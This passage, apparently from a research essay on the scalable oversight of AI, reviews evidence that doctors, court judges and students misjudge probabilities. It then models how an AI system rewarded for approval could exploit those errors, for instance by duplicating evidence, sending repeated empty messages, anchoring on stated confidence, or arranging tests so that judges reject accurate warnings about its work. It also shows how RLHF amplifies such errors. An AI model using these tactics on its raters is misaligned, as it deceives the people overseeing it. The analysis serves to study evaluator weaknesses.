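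Discussion can help only if somebody in the group sees the answer and convinces the others. A third of people working alone for payment got the Linda problem wrong. If one person who saw the answer could always convince the other two, only about 4 per cent of the paid groups of three would have failed, but 10 per cent of their members got it wrong. Discussion can help less with base-rate problems, because fewer people can solve them. If one person in ten can solve a problem, 73 per cent of groups of three contain nobody who can.

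A developer can pay judges for accuracy only if it knows which verdicts are accurate. If it does not know, it could pay them for agreeing with one another, but that would reward a shared error as much as a correct verdict.

### Experts in the subject

In the best-known test of doctors, from 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys questioned 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard Medical School. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time, and asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. If the test misses no cases, its likelihood ratio is 20 and the answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer was 95 per cent.

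Four decades later, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, nine in ten of them doctors, almost the same question (*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021). The median answer was 95 per cent among both experienced doctors and those still in training. Between the two studies, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer had found that clinicians solved such problems about 10 per cent of the time when the figures were given as conditional probabilities. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* lists eight other studies in which clinicians struggled with the same task.

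Medical knowledge does not help with an invented disease, so Morgan and colleagues also described realistic patients to the practitioners. One was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no particular risk of breast cancer. According to published evidence, the probability that she has breast cancer is 0.2 to 0.3 per cent before a mammogram and 3 to 9 per cent after a positive one. The practitioners' median estimates were 5 per cent and 50 per cent. They also overestimated the probability of pneumonia, heart disease and urinary infection. When a patient had a positive stress test, 78 per cent said they would treat her for heart disease, although the probability that she had it was at most 11 per cent.

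The practitioners made two mistakes. They started from the wrong base rate, and they overestimated how informative the tests were. Dividing a practitioner's odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the practitioner in effect used. For a positive mammogram the median ratio was 44, not far above the published range of 13 to 33. If the practitioners had applied that ratio to a base rate of 0.25 per cent, their estimate would have been about 10 per cent, so most of the error came from the base rate they started with. For heart disease they also treated the stress test as eight to ten times as informative as it is.

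In most experiments on base-rate neglect, the experimenter supplies the base rate. The practitioners in Morgan's study had to estimate it themselves, and their estimate for breast cancer was about twenty times too high. Experts judging AI outputs could also start from a badly wrong base rate, even if they combined it with the evidence perfectly.

Specialists also overestimate the probability of sequences of events in their own field. *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) surveyed 215 obstetricians and lung specialists. The obstetricians read about a baby whose position in labour made a normal birth impossible unless it turned. They estimated the probability that the mother would deliver normally, that the baby would turn, and that the delivery would be normal if it did. The lung specialists estimated the probability that a biopsy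 would reveal cancer, which requires both that the patient has cancer and that the biopsy finds it.

Seventy-eight per cent of the doctors made what Arkes and colleagues counted as a conjunction error, a broad definition that includes giving the whole sequence the same probability as one of its steps. A measure that avoids this problem compares each doctor's estimate for the whole sequence with the product of their estimates for the two steps, which is the probability they should have given. The doctors' estimates were higher than the product by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the survey, and only one of the 215 doctors gave exactly the product. Asking one group of obstetricians about the steps first did not help, and doctors with decades of practice did no better than more recent graduates.

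The doctors' estimates also varied widely, from 2 to 93 per cent for a single step. Averaging them would reduce that variation but not the shared tendency to overestimate the probability of the whole sequence.

Medical versions of the Linda problem produce similar results. According to *From is to ought, and back*, most physicians judge that a patient with a blood clot in the lung is more likely to have both breathlessness and weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness with or without breathlessness. Breathlessness is a typical symptom of such a clot and weakness on one side is not, so adding breathlessness makes the description fit the diagnosis better even though it makes the event less probable.

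Courts face a related problem, because lawyers on both sides choose what the judge hears. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States. In one problem, a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Barrels break loose 90 per cent of the time when workers secure them negligently and 1 per cent of the time when they do not, and workers are negligent with one barrel in 1,000. The prior odds of negligence are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 90, so the probability that negligence caused the accident is about 8 per cent. About 41 per cent of the magistrates chose the correct range, 0 to 25 per cent, and almost as many chose 76 to 100 per cent. Guthrie and colleagues considered this somewhat better than how lay people perform.

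Anchoring affected the magistrates as well. All of them decided how much to award an injured plaintiff, but some first ruled on a baseless request to dismiss the case, which claimed that the damages fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Those who ruled on the request awarded an average of $882,000, and the others $1,249,000. The ABA Journal's *‘Cognitive Traps’ Ensnare Judges Taking Instant Survey* (2008) reported a similar result from an informal poll at a lawyers' convention. Most of those who heard that a plaintiff had offered to settle for $100,000 thought a judge would value his pain and suffering at $500,000 to $2 million, while most of those who heard of a $10 million offer said $1 million to $5 million.

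Professional experience doesn't seem to make court judges more reflective than other educated people. When researchers gave 295 Florida trial judges three short reasoning problems, nearly a third answered none correctly, and those who erred tended to choose the intuitive answer. The judges did about as well as other well-educated adults, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making*.

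### Experts in probability

Doctors and court judges know their fields but seldom calculate with probabilities. People who have studied statistics do better, as long as they can see that the problem calls for statistics. When Tversky and Kahneman had people rate the two statements about Linda separately, 82 per cent of undergraduates rated the conjunction higher, compared with 36 per cent of the 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, about 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, made the mistake.

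An AI system's explanation is more like the long list. It doesn't prompt the judge to compare the full story with a shorter version, so a judge who knows the rule still has to notice that it applies.

Having taken a course is also a poor measure of statistical skill. Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, tested 153 hospital doctors in training in Athens, more than 80 per cent of whom had studied biostatistics. Only two answered all seven biostatistics questions correctly. Those with higher scores were less likely to commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely next. On a conjunction problem, only 31 per cent avoided ranking two diseases together as more likely than the rarer one alone. In a pilot test, several participants still resisted the mathematical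 reading of the problem after a long discussion.

Forecasting tournaments offer the most encouraging evidence about training and selection. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran contests in which thousands of volunteers assigned probabilities to political and economic events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, randomly chose some of its forecasters to take a tutorial lasting less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start with the base rate, which is how often similar events had happened before.

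The tournaments measured accuracy by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 and one of 60 per cent scores 0.16. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported that the tutorial improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. That is a good result for an hour's training, but small in absolute terms. A 10 per cent improvement would take a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which narrows the gap between forecast and outcome from about 45 percentage points to 42.

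Selecting the best forecasters revealed much larger differences between people. Each year the project named the top 2 per cent of its forecasters as superforecasters. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70 per cent of them stayed in the top group the following year, which luck could not explain. They also seem less prone to an error closely related to the conjunction fallacy. Ordinary forecasters put the chance that the Syrian government would fall at 40 per cent when asked about the next three months and 41 per cent when asked about the next six. Superforecasters said 15 and 24 per cent. The longer period includes the shorter one, and the superforecasters' answers allowed more for the extra time.

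Superforecasters might therefore make good judges of AI outputs, especially when the verdict depends on weighing uncertain evidence. The project could identify them only because every question eventually had an answer and every forecaster made many scored forecasts.

### Training people out of the errors

Outside the tournaments, training has had modest effects on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Training reduced errors by 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained student did better than about 60 per cent of untrained ones. This may overstate the benefit, because every trial had a high or unclear risk of distorted results and there were signs that successful trials were more likely to be published. The representativeness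 heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman blamed for both base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, was among the tendencies that seemed hard to change.

Longer courses may achieve more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 students at an American university, of whom 113 took a critical thinking class and the rest took other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught five simple rules, such as not to infer causes from correlations alone, then spent the semester giving students varied cases in which they had to notice that a rule applied. Students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (a very strong reason). In a case where someone used money already spent as a reason to continue, the trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students'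 stayed at 5.5. The trained students made large gains on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy, on which students had done well from the start.

After the class, students still accepted two sound arguments, rating them only slightly lower than before, so the class had not simply taught them to reject everything. This matters for oversight because the ratings of a judge who distrusts every answer are no more useful than those of a judge who trusts them all.

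Sixteen months later, trained students still did better than untrained students on new questions, though the benefit had faded for some rules. Their average rating of a weak causal argument had risen from 2.3 at the end of the class to 3.4, compared with 5.0 among untrained students. But only 28 of the 113 trained students answered this survey, and they may have been the keenest. Students had also chosen their own classes, and only one question tested each rule.

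None of the five rules concerned base rates, conjunctions or evidence from a shared source. Bishop and colleagues chose simple rules partly because earlier research suggested that people learn them more easily than rules that require calculation, such as Bayes' theorem. They do cite one success with errors closer to these, a 2015 experiment by Carey Morewedge and colleagues. Training videos reduced several biases, including anchoring and representativeness, by more than a standard deviation when measured two months later. Most successful programmes have had about half that effect, and researchers have seldom tested people more than a few weeks after training.

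In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had some success teaching people to use base rates. Some learned to put percentages into Bayes' rule, and others learned to restate the percentages as numbers of cases. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the second group remembered its method for longer. This training helps only when a judge has figures to restate, and an AI system's answer often contains none.

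Few experiments have tested whether training improves people's reasoning when they haven't been told that it is being examined. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* describes one in which students decided whether a racing team should compete in cold weather that was almost certain to destroy its engine. Students who took debiasing training before working on the case were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior course than students who took it afterwards. The students had picked their own training dates, but the difference held among those who trained within a day of the case. The mistake studied was looking for evidence that confirms a favoured view, so the result shows that training can carry over to a new setting, but not that it would do so for errors about base rates.

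### Judges who rate AI outputs

None of these experiments involved people rating AI outputs. Many raters work in less favourable conditions, often with a few minutes for each answer and quick changes of topic. More time alone would probably not help much with base-rate errors, since Enke's students spent five to seven minutes on a short problem and about nine in ten still got it wrong. It could help more with mistakes like the bat-and-ball error, which a second look is enough to correct.

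Constant changes of topic also make it harder for a judge of AI outputs to know how often a particular system is right about a particular kind of question. That figure may change with every new version of the system, whereas a doctor can look up how common breast cancer is. If specialists can be wrong by a factor of twenty about a common disease, a generalist's guess about a new model deserves little trust.

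Judges also seldom learn whether they were right. A forecaster sees whether the event happens, but someone who approves a convincing wrong answer usually never discovers the mistake. Developers could supply some of this feedback by mixing in answers they have already checked. Suppose a judge believes certain solutions have a 75 per cent chance of being correct, when the true figure is 43 per cent. Out of ten checked solutions, the judge would expect seven or eight to be correct but would typically find about four. Smaller errors take more answers to detect. With 100 checked answers, chance alone typically shifts the share of correct ones by about 5 percentage points, so an overestimate of 10 points would only just stand out.

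Developers could use the same checked answers to select judges, much as the Good Judgment Project selected superforecasters. But the questions whose answers developers can check tend to be easier, and people who do well on them may do no better than others when an answer is too hard for anyone to verify. OpenAI instead chose contractors for InstructGPT partly by how closely their rankings of answers agreed with those of its own researchers. This excludes careless people, but not people who make the same errors as the researchers.

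Asking judges how confident they are may not identify the good ones either. Enke's students rated their confidence from 0 to 7. The average was 5.3 for the problems on base rates, although about four in five of their answers were wrong, and 6.2 for puzzles like the bat and ball, where about three in five were wrong. These averages suggest that a judge who makes one of these errors will often feel too little doubt to check the answer, though they don't show whether the students who were right felt surer than the rest.

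Even successful training would leave some bias for an AI system to exploit. Suppose again that judges prefer the more detailed of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, which gives that answer a reward about 0.4 higher. Training that lowered the figure to 55 per cent would halve the difference in reward, to about 0.2. The reward would still favour detail, but a penalty or competing preference that was too weak to outweigh the original difference might be strong enough to outweigh the smaller one.

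## How much a persuader can gain from each error

If neither training nor payment removes a judge's bias, the damage depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepts because of it. Economists have a theory for calculating this, in which a persuader chooses what evidence to produce and a judge sees the evidence and decides. The calculations give the most an AI system could gain from a judge's error under stated conditions, which may be far more than any existing system gains.

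This section uses the same example for every error. An AI system makes claims about computer programs, such as that a change is safe to release, and 30 per cent of its claims are true. The judge knows this base rate and accepts a claim if its probability is at least 50 per cent. The system earns a reward for every claim the judge accepts, true or false. It chooses how to test its claims and reports each result honestly, and the judge knows what kind of test it has chosen.

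### A judge who makes no errors

Without any tests, the judge rejects every claim, because 30 per cent is below the bar. With a test that always reveals the truth, the judge accepts the 30 per cent of claims that are true. The system can do better than either with a test that is deliberately imperfect, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Suppose every true claim passes the test and a fraction x of the false ones pass too. A pass is then 1/x times as probable for a true claim as for a false one, and Bayes' rule gives

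odds after a pass = (3/7) × (1/x).

The judge accepts if these odds are at least even, which requires x to be no more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At exactly 3/7, the judge accepts all the true claims (30 per cent of the total) and 3/7 of the false ones (3/7 of 70 per cent, or another 30 per cent). The judge therefore accepts 60 per cent of all claims, and half of those are false.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, which has the same numbers, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The court judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor planned the investigation to get convictions. The judge still convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, and each conviction is reasonable given the evidence.

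No honest test can get this judge to accept more than 60 per cent of claims. A Bayesian judge's probabilities for the claims must average 30 per cent, because 30 per cent of the claims are true. If the judge accepted more than 60 per cent of them, each with a probability of at least 50 per cent, the average would be above 30 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, so a persuader can design a test to produce any spread of beliefs that has the right average.

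This makes finding the best test a geometry problem. One can plot the persuader's payoff against the judge's belief, stretch a string over the top of the graph, and read the string's height at the base rate. Here the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50 per cent and 1 for beliefs of 50 per cent or more. The string therefore rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 per cent to 1 at 50 per cent, and its height at the base rate of 30 per cent is 0.6.

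The judge gets 70 per cent of verdicts right by accepting all the true claims and rejecting the false ones that fail the test. A judge who rejected every claim without looking would also be right 70 per cent of the time, so the test has improved the system's results but not the judge's.

### Base-rate neglect and conservatism

With the exponents from Grether's formula, a for the base rate and b for the evidence, the odds after a pass become

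(3/7)^a × (1/x)^b,

and the judge accepts as long as x is no more than (3/7)^(a/b). For a judge who gives the base rate half its proper weight (a = 0.5, b = 1), x can rise to the square root of 3/7, or about 65 per cent. Adding 65 per cent of the false claims to all the true ones brings acceptance to 76 per cent. A judge who ignores the base rate starts from even odds and accepts every claim, even if the test is one that nothing fails. A conservative judge (a = 1, b = 0.7) needs stronger evidence, so x must fall to about 30 per cent, and acceptance falls to 51 per cent.

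| Judge | False claims that pass | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that are false | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 43% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Half weight on the base rate | 65% | 76% | 60% | 54% |
| No weight on the base rate | 100% | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Conservative, b = 0.7 | 30% | 51% | 41% | 79% |

Conservatism protects the judge against a single message, because the system has to choose a more informative test to get any claim accepted. The conservative judge's verdicts are therefore more accurate than a perfect reasoner's.

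*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) explains a method that works for both errors. With many errors, the judge's belief depends only on the base rate and the correct probability. We can therefore find the lowest correct probability at which the judge accepts a claim, and treat the judge as a Bayesian with that threshold. The threshold is 39.6 per cent for the judge who half-neglects the base rate and 59 per cent for the conservative judge. Under the persuader's best policy, the judge accepts all the true claims, and every accepted claim has a correct probability exactly at the threshold, so the share accepted is 30 per cent divided by the threshold. This again gives 76 per cent and 51 per cent.

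Because only the ratio of a to b matters, the two errors can offset each other. A judge with both exponents at 0.5 responds to this system exactly as a Bayesian would. In every row of Benjamin's averages that contains both exponents, a is larger than b, so conservatism has the larger effect. With his figures for people who saw all the evidence at once (a = 0.60, b = 0.20), the system would get 36 per cent of its claims accepted, and with those for people paid for accuracy (a = 0.43, b = 0.38) it would get 57 per cent. A system with one message would do worse against either judge than against a Bayesian.

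Problems that tell a story give the opposite result. The description of Jack, the man who likes mathematical puzzles, produced an a of about 0.12. Combined with Benjamin's b of 0.70 for a single piece of evidence, this would let the system get 91 per cent of its claims accepted. The two numbers come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that base-rate neglect helps a system far more if it can make the judge think about a particular case instead of a sample.

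The gain also depends on how probable a claim must be for the judge to accept it. If the judge requires a probability of 90 per cent, the system can get 33 per cent of its claims past a Bayesian, 35 per cent past a judge who gives the base rate half weight, and 38 per cent past one who ignores it. Most of the persuasion has to come from the test at this threshold, so the judge's treatment of the base rate makes little difference. A high threshold can also lead the judge to reject true claims that lack strong evidence, but this doesn't happen in the example because it assumes that the system can produce strong evidence for every true claim.

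De Clippel and Zhang's method also covers judges who start from the wrong base rate and judges whose beliefs drift towards a fixed figure, so we can use it to estimate how much a persuader gains from two other errors. Overestimating the probability of a detailed story has a similar effect to starting from the wrong base rate. The doctors Arkes and colleagues surveyed overestimated the probability of a sequence of events by 13 to 20 percentage points. If a detailed story makes a judge start from 45 per cent instead of 30, the system can get 87 per cent of its claims accepted.

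An anchor acts like the fixed figure. Suppose the system always says it is 95 per cent confident, and the judge's final belief is an average that gives this number a weight of 20 per cent. Acceptance then rises to 77 per cent. If the weight is 31 per cent or more, the judge accepts every claim without testing it. The students in Nairobi gave anchors a weight of about 50 per cent, but they were guessing at unfamiliar quantities, and a judge who knows the base rate would probably give an anchor less weight.

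De Clippel and Zhang model a conservative judge as one who averages the old belief with the correct new one. They prove that a persuader who cares only about the verdict always prefers a less conservative judge. An AI system whose reward depends only on approval is a persuader of this kind. Persuaders who also care about the truth have no such consistent preference. In one of the paper's examples, a manager decides whether to start a venture and whether Abe or Bob should run it, and Abe gathers the evidence. Abe wants to run the venture if it is likely to succeed, but the manager will choose Bob if they believe the probability of success exceeds 80 per cent. With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best expected payoff is 0.25. With a slightly conservative manager, Abe can produce better evidence without pushing the manager's belief past 80 per cent, and the payoff rises to 0.30.

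A bias can help the person who has it, too. De Clippel and Zhang describe a customer who is prejudiced against a product and a seller who decides what to reveal about it. Up to a point, the prejudice leads to better purchases, because the seller has to save its recommendation for when the product suits the customer well. A stronger prejudice makes the customer miss products worth buying, and if it is strong enough, nothing the seller reveals can persuade the customer to buy.

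### Repeated messages

So far the system has been limited to sending one message. More messages would not help it against a Bayesian judge, because a single test can achieve whatever a series of tests can, but they can help against a conservative judge, as Azrieli and Das (2026) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*. Their model uses the averaging version of conservatism and applies it again after each message.

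Suppose the judge gives the correct new belief a weight of only 0.2. Conclusive proof of a claim should raise its probability from 30 to 100 per cent, but this judge moves only to 44 per cent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) and rejects the claim, so no single message can get a claim accepted. A second proof raises the judge's belief to 55 per cent, and the judge accepts. Repetition helps both the system and the judge here, because the accepted claims are true.

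Repeated testing can also get false claims accepted, because a conservative judge never quite rules anything out. With a weight of 0.7, a single message gets about 51 per cent of claims accepted, much as in Grether's version. The claims that fail the first test are all false. A Bayesian judge would be certain of this and ignore any further results, but the conservative judge still gives each claim a 9 per cent chance of being true. The system can then run a second test that every true claim would pass and that about one in 21 false claims passes. After a pass, the conservative judge's estimate rises from 9 to 50 per cent, and the judge accepts the claim. The second test raises total acceptance from 51.2 to 53.5 per cent, and further tests would add a little more.

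Azrieli and Das do not find the best series of messages, which is hard even in simple cases, but their reasoning implies an upper limit on how often this judge accepts a claim. When a claim is false, honest evidence cannot on average raise the judge's belief above its initial 30 per cent, so the belief can reach 50 per cent for at most 60 per cent of false claims. If the judge also accepts every true claim, it accepts at most 72 per cent of all claims. So the averaging kind of conservatism might conceivably lead a judge to accept more than the 60 per cent that a Bayesian accepts.

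How much a persuader gains from repetition depends on the way in which the judge is conservative. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) proves that a persuader gains nothing from repetition if the judge's only error is a b below 1 in Grether's formula. Such a judge discounts evidence by the same factor however the persuader divides it, so three tests in a row have the same effect as one test that combines them. At least in this example, the two kinds of conservative judge respond almost identically to a single message, so an experiment with single messages could easily miss a difference that matters over a long exchange.

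A judge who neglects base rates is much more vulnerable to repetition, because the judge discounts earlier beliefs again with each new message. In Grether's formula, this happens even when the message is empty. With an a of 0.5, two empty messages raise the judge's belief from 30 per cent to 40 and then to 45. If the system then presents its test, it can get 93 per cent of its claims accepted instead of 76. Kobayashi shows that, with enough empty messages, acceptance approaches 100 per cent from any base rate. He considers this result unnatural in some settings and suggests that modellers may need to limit the number of messages or use a different formula.

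Benjamin's averages for evidence that arrives piece by piece (a = 0.88, b = 0.53) give less extreme results. One message gets 47 per cent of claims accepted, well below the Bayesian figure. Four empty messages followed by a test get 60 per cent accepted, and nine followed by a test get 75 per cent. A judge who resists a single message better than a Bayesian could thus be easier to persuade in a long conversation. This calculation assumes that every empty message makes the judge discount the base rate, which the experiments with uninformative descriptions only partly support.

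### One piece of evidence, many copies

A persuader can gain more from correlation neglect than from any of these errors. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. One such result should raise the judge's probability for the claim from 30 to 46 per cent, which is below the bar for accepting it. If the system presents the result in a summary, again in a table and again in a log, and the judge mistakes these for three independent results, the judge will multiply the odds by 2 three times. That gives odds of 3/7 × 8 = 24/7, or a probability of 77 per cent, and the judge accepts the claim.

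A judge who mistakes K copies of the same evidence for independent evidence gives it K times its proper weight, which is a b of K in Grether's formula. The system can therefore choose a less informative test and make up for it with copies. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) works out the system's best policy. With two copies, 65 per cent of false claims can pass and the judge accepts 76 per cent of all claims, exactly as if the judge had given the base rate half weight. The judge accepts 83 per cent of all claims with three copies and 94 per cent with ten. With ten copies, 92 per cent of false claims pass the test, so it hardly separates true claims from false ones.

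Copies also overcome the two protections described above. If a conservative judge with a b of 0.7 sees three copies, the effective b is 2.1 and acceptance rises from 51 to 77 per cent. Raising the bar to 90 per cent removed most of the gain from base-rate neglect, but 55 per cent of claims still pass that bar with three copies, and 82 per cent pass with ten.

Replacing the judge's bar does not work for this error, because the judge's belief depends on the number of copies as well as on the correct probability. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the error can never harm the persuader, who can always present the evidence only once.

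Levy and colleagues also prove the stronger result that a persuader with an unlimited number of signals can bring the judge as close as it likes to any belief it chooses, with probability approaching 1. It can choose a different belief for each state of the world, so it could convince the judge that false claims are true and true claims are false. Copies alone cannot do this, because a result that counts in favour of a claim must be more common among true claims than among false ones. Copying that result will therefore always convince the judge of a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones.

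The persuader has to make the signals disagree in a planned way to mislead the judge in both directions, making false claims seem likely and true claims seem unlikely. In a new example from Levy and colleagues, half of all claims are true, and the persuader succeeds if the judge gives a false claim a probability of at least two-thirds or a true claim a probability of at most one-third. The persuader can succeed a third of the time with one test, and always succeeds less than half the time with copies of one test.

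The persuader can succeed two times in three with ten tests that are each right 60 per cent of the time. It arranges for a true claim to pass all ten tests with probability one-third and exactly four with probability two-thirds. A false claim fails all ten or passes exactly six, with the same probabilities. Each test still passes 60 per cent of true claims (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4), so a judge who checked the tests one at a time would find each to be 60 per cent accurate, as expected.

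Only true claims pass exactly four tests, so a judge who knew how the persuader had arranged the tests would be certain that a claim with four passes and six failures is true. A judge who thinks the tests are independent instead lets each pass cancel a failure. The two remaining failures give odds of (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 9, that the claim is true, which is a probability of 31 per cent.

This is easier with many tests because each test can then be very weak. A judge who expects independent results also expects the share of passes to be close to a particular figure, and treats a small departure from it as strong evidence. A system that seeks only approval does not need such arrangements, since copies are enough. The arrangements would matter to a system that wanted the judge to reject certain true claims, such as an accurate warning about its own work.

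Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case, in which the judge notices no overlap and the persuader may have many signals. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants partly allowed for overlap. If a judge counts three copies as two independent results, the system gets 76 per cent of its claims accepted instead of 83. But a judge who works out a separate probability from each copy and then averages them stays at 46 per cent, however many copies there are. De Clippel and Zhang find that a persuader who cares only about the verdict can gain no more from this kind of judge than from a Bayesian.

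### If the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the system keeps to its policy after it sees the results, and that the judge knows the policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a reasonable approximation in several settings. For example, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in a major journal must register a trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader who isn't bound to a policy can gain no more from a Bayesian judge than one who is. If the system could report a pass for any claim, it would do so for every claim, so a pass would carry no information and the judge would reject every claim.

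The proof applies to judges who correctly anticipate what the persuader will do. A judge who believes that 43 per cent of false claims pass, when all of them do, accepts every claim. A perfect reasoner with outdated figures then does as badly as a judge who ignores the base rate. Judges of AI outputs can easily have outdated figures after a new round of training. However, a model's policy stays the same between updates, so a developer could check a sample of claims and tell judges how often false ones pass.

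Some of the gains from base-rate neglect do not depend on commitment. A judge who gives the base rate no weight accepts claims without evidence, so the persuader can send empty messages, which cannot be false.

The calculations also assume that the system knows which error the judge makes, and the system can lose by guessing wrong. If it uses a test that 65 per cent of false claims pass, a judge who half-neglects the base rate accepts 76 per cent of all claims. A Bayesian accepts none, because the probability that a claim is true given that it passed the test is 39.6 per cent, which is too low to accept. If the system cannot tell the two kinds of judge apart, exploiting the error gets more claims accepted only when more than 79 per cent of judges make it. Otherwise the system should use the policy that is best against a Bayesian, because both kinds of judge accept the claims that pass under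 it.

De Clippel and Zhang extend their method to this kind of uncertainty and to a persuader who fears small, unpredictable mistakes. To be sure of acceptance even when the judge's belief is 5 percentage points too low, the system must raise the probability of each accepted claim to 55 per cent, which reduces acceptance from 60 to 55 per cent. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) studies a persuader who does not know the judge's starting belief and prepares for the least favourable one, and finds that this persuader also hedges.

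The persuader may not know the base rate. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If the court convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the rate of guilt could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on how strong the evidence was in past cases. A system in training has an advantage over this prosecutor because it can vary its answers and find out which ones judges approve.

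A persuader that shares the judge's error may gain less from it. In an earlier version of their paper, Azrieli and Das (2025) proved that when both sides have the bias, a persuader sending repeated messages gains exactly as much as it would if neither had it. This might limit a language model that learned human errors from text and made the same errors when planning its messages, but it would not limit selection in training, which rewards whatever judges approve, regardless of how likely the model thinks it is to persuade them.

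Finally, these models include no opponent. An opponent who pointed out that the three results were really one would lower the judge's probability from 77 per cent to 46, and the judge would reject the claim. But the opponent can also exploit the judge's error. Suppose the opponent has a result that is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This cancels the system's result, so the probability should stay at 30 per cent. If both sides present copies of their results as new evidence, and the system presents two more copies than its opponent, the judge ends at 63 per cent and accepts the claim.

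According to Azrieli and Das, economic research on several persuaders who speak in turn has considered only Bayesian judges. Adding a persuader does not always help even a Bayesian judge. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that if hiding or falsifying evidence has a cost, then under some conditions each persuader reveals more when the others do. If disclosing evidence has a cost, each reveals less when the others reveal more, and adding a persuader can leave the judge worse off.

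## How training can find errors that judges make

The persuaders in these economic models calculate their best policy. A system in training can reach a similar policy by trial and error, because training scores many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common.

### Selection favours error as well as quality

We can write an answer's rating as

rating = true quality + systematic error,

where the error is the amount by which judges overrate the answer. Random differences between judges add a third term, but a reward model trained on many verdicts removes most of it.

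The simplest form of selection is best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Suppose N is 100 and each rating is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's error, which vary independently and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with variances of 1 and 0.25. The ratings then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer's rating is about 2.80 above the mean. Error accounts for a fifth of the variance in ratings, so it also accounts for a fifth of that difference. The winning answer is therefore about 2.24 better than the average answer, and judges overrate it by about 0.56.

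In this case quality rises four times as much as error. The result is worse when the answers differ less in quality.

| Variance of quality | Gain in rating | Gain in quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

In the last row, every answer is equally good, so the whole gain in ratings comes from judges' errors. A developer who watched only the ratings would still see an improvement.

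Stronger selection increases both parts. Keeping the best of 10,000 answers raises quality by 3.44 and error by 0.86 in the first case. The proportions stay the same only because both parts follow a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also contains a trick that adds 5 points to its rating and nothing to its quality. If the developer keeps the highest-rated of 100 answers, that answer contains the trick about 9 per cent of the time, because most batches have no answer with the trick. With batches of 1,000, the highest-rated answer contains the trick more than half the time.

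*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result that doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the frequency of each answer by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of answers that score no higher. When N is 100, an answer that outscores 99 per cent of the others becomes about 37 times as common, while one that outscores 90 per cent almost disappears. A feature therefore spreads if it is more common among the very highest-scoring answers than among answers in general, even if it doesn't raise the average score.

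RLHF works in a similar way and can make a mild preference among judges almost universal in the system's answers. In the ideal case, it multiplies the frequency of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. In an earlier example, judges preferred the more detailed of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time, which multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by 1.5 to the power β. If half the answers were detailed before training, the share rises to 60 per cent when β is 1, to 88 per cent when β is 5 and to 98 per cent when β is 10.

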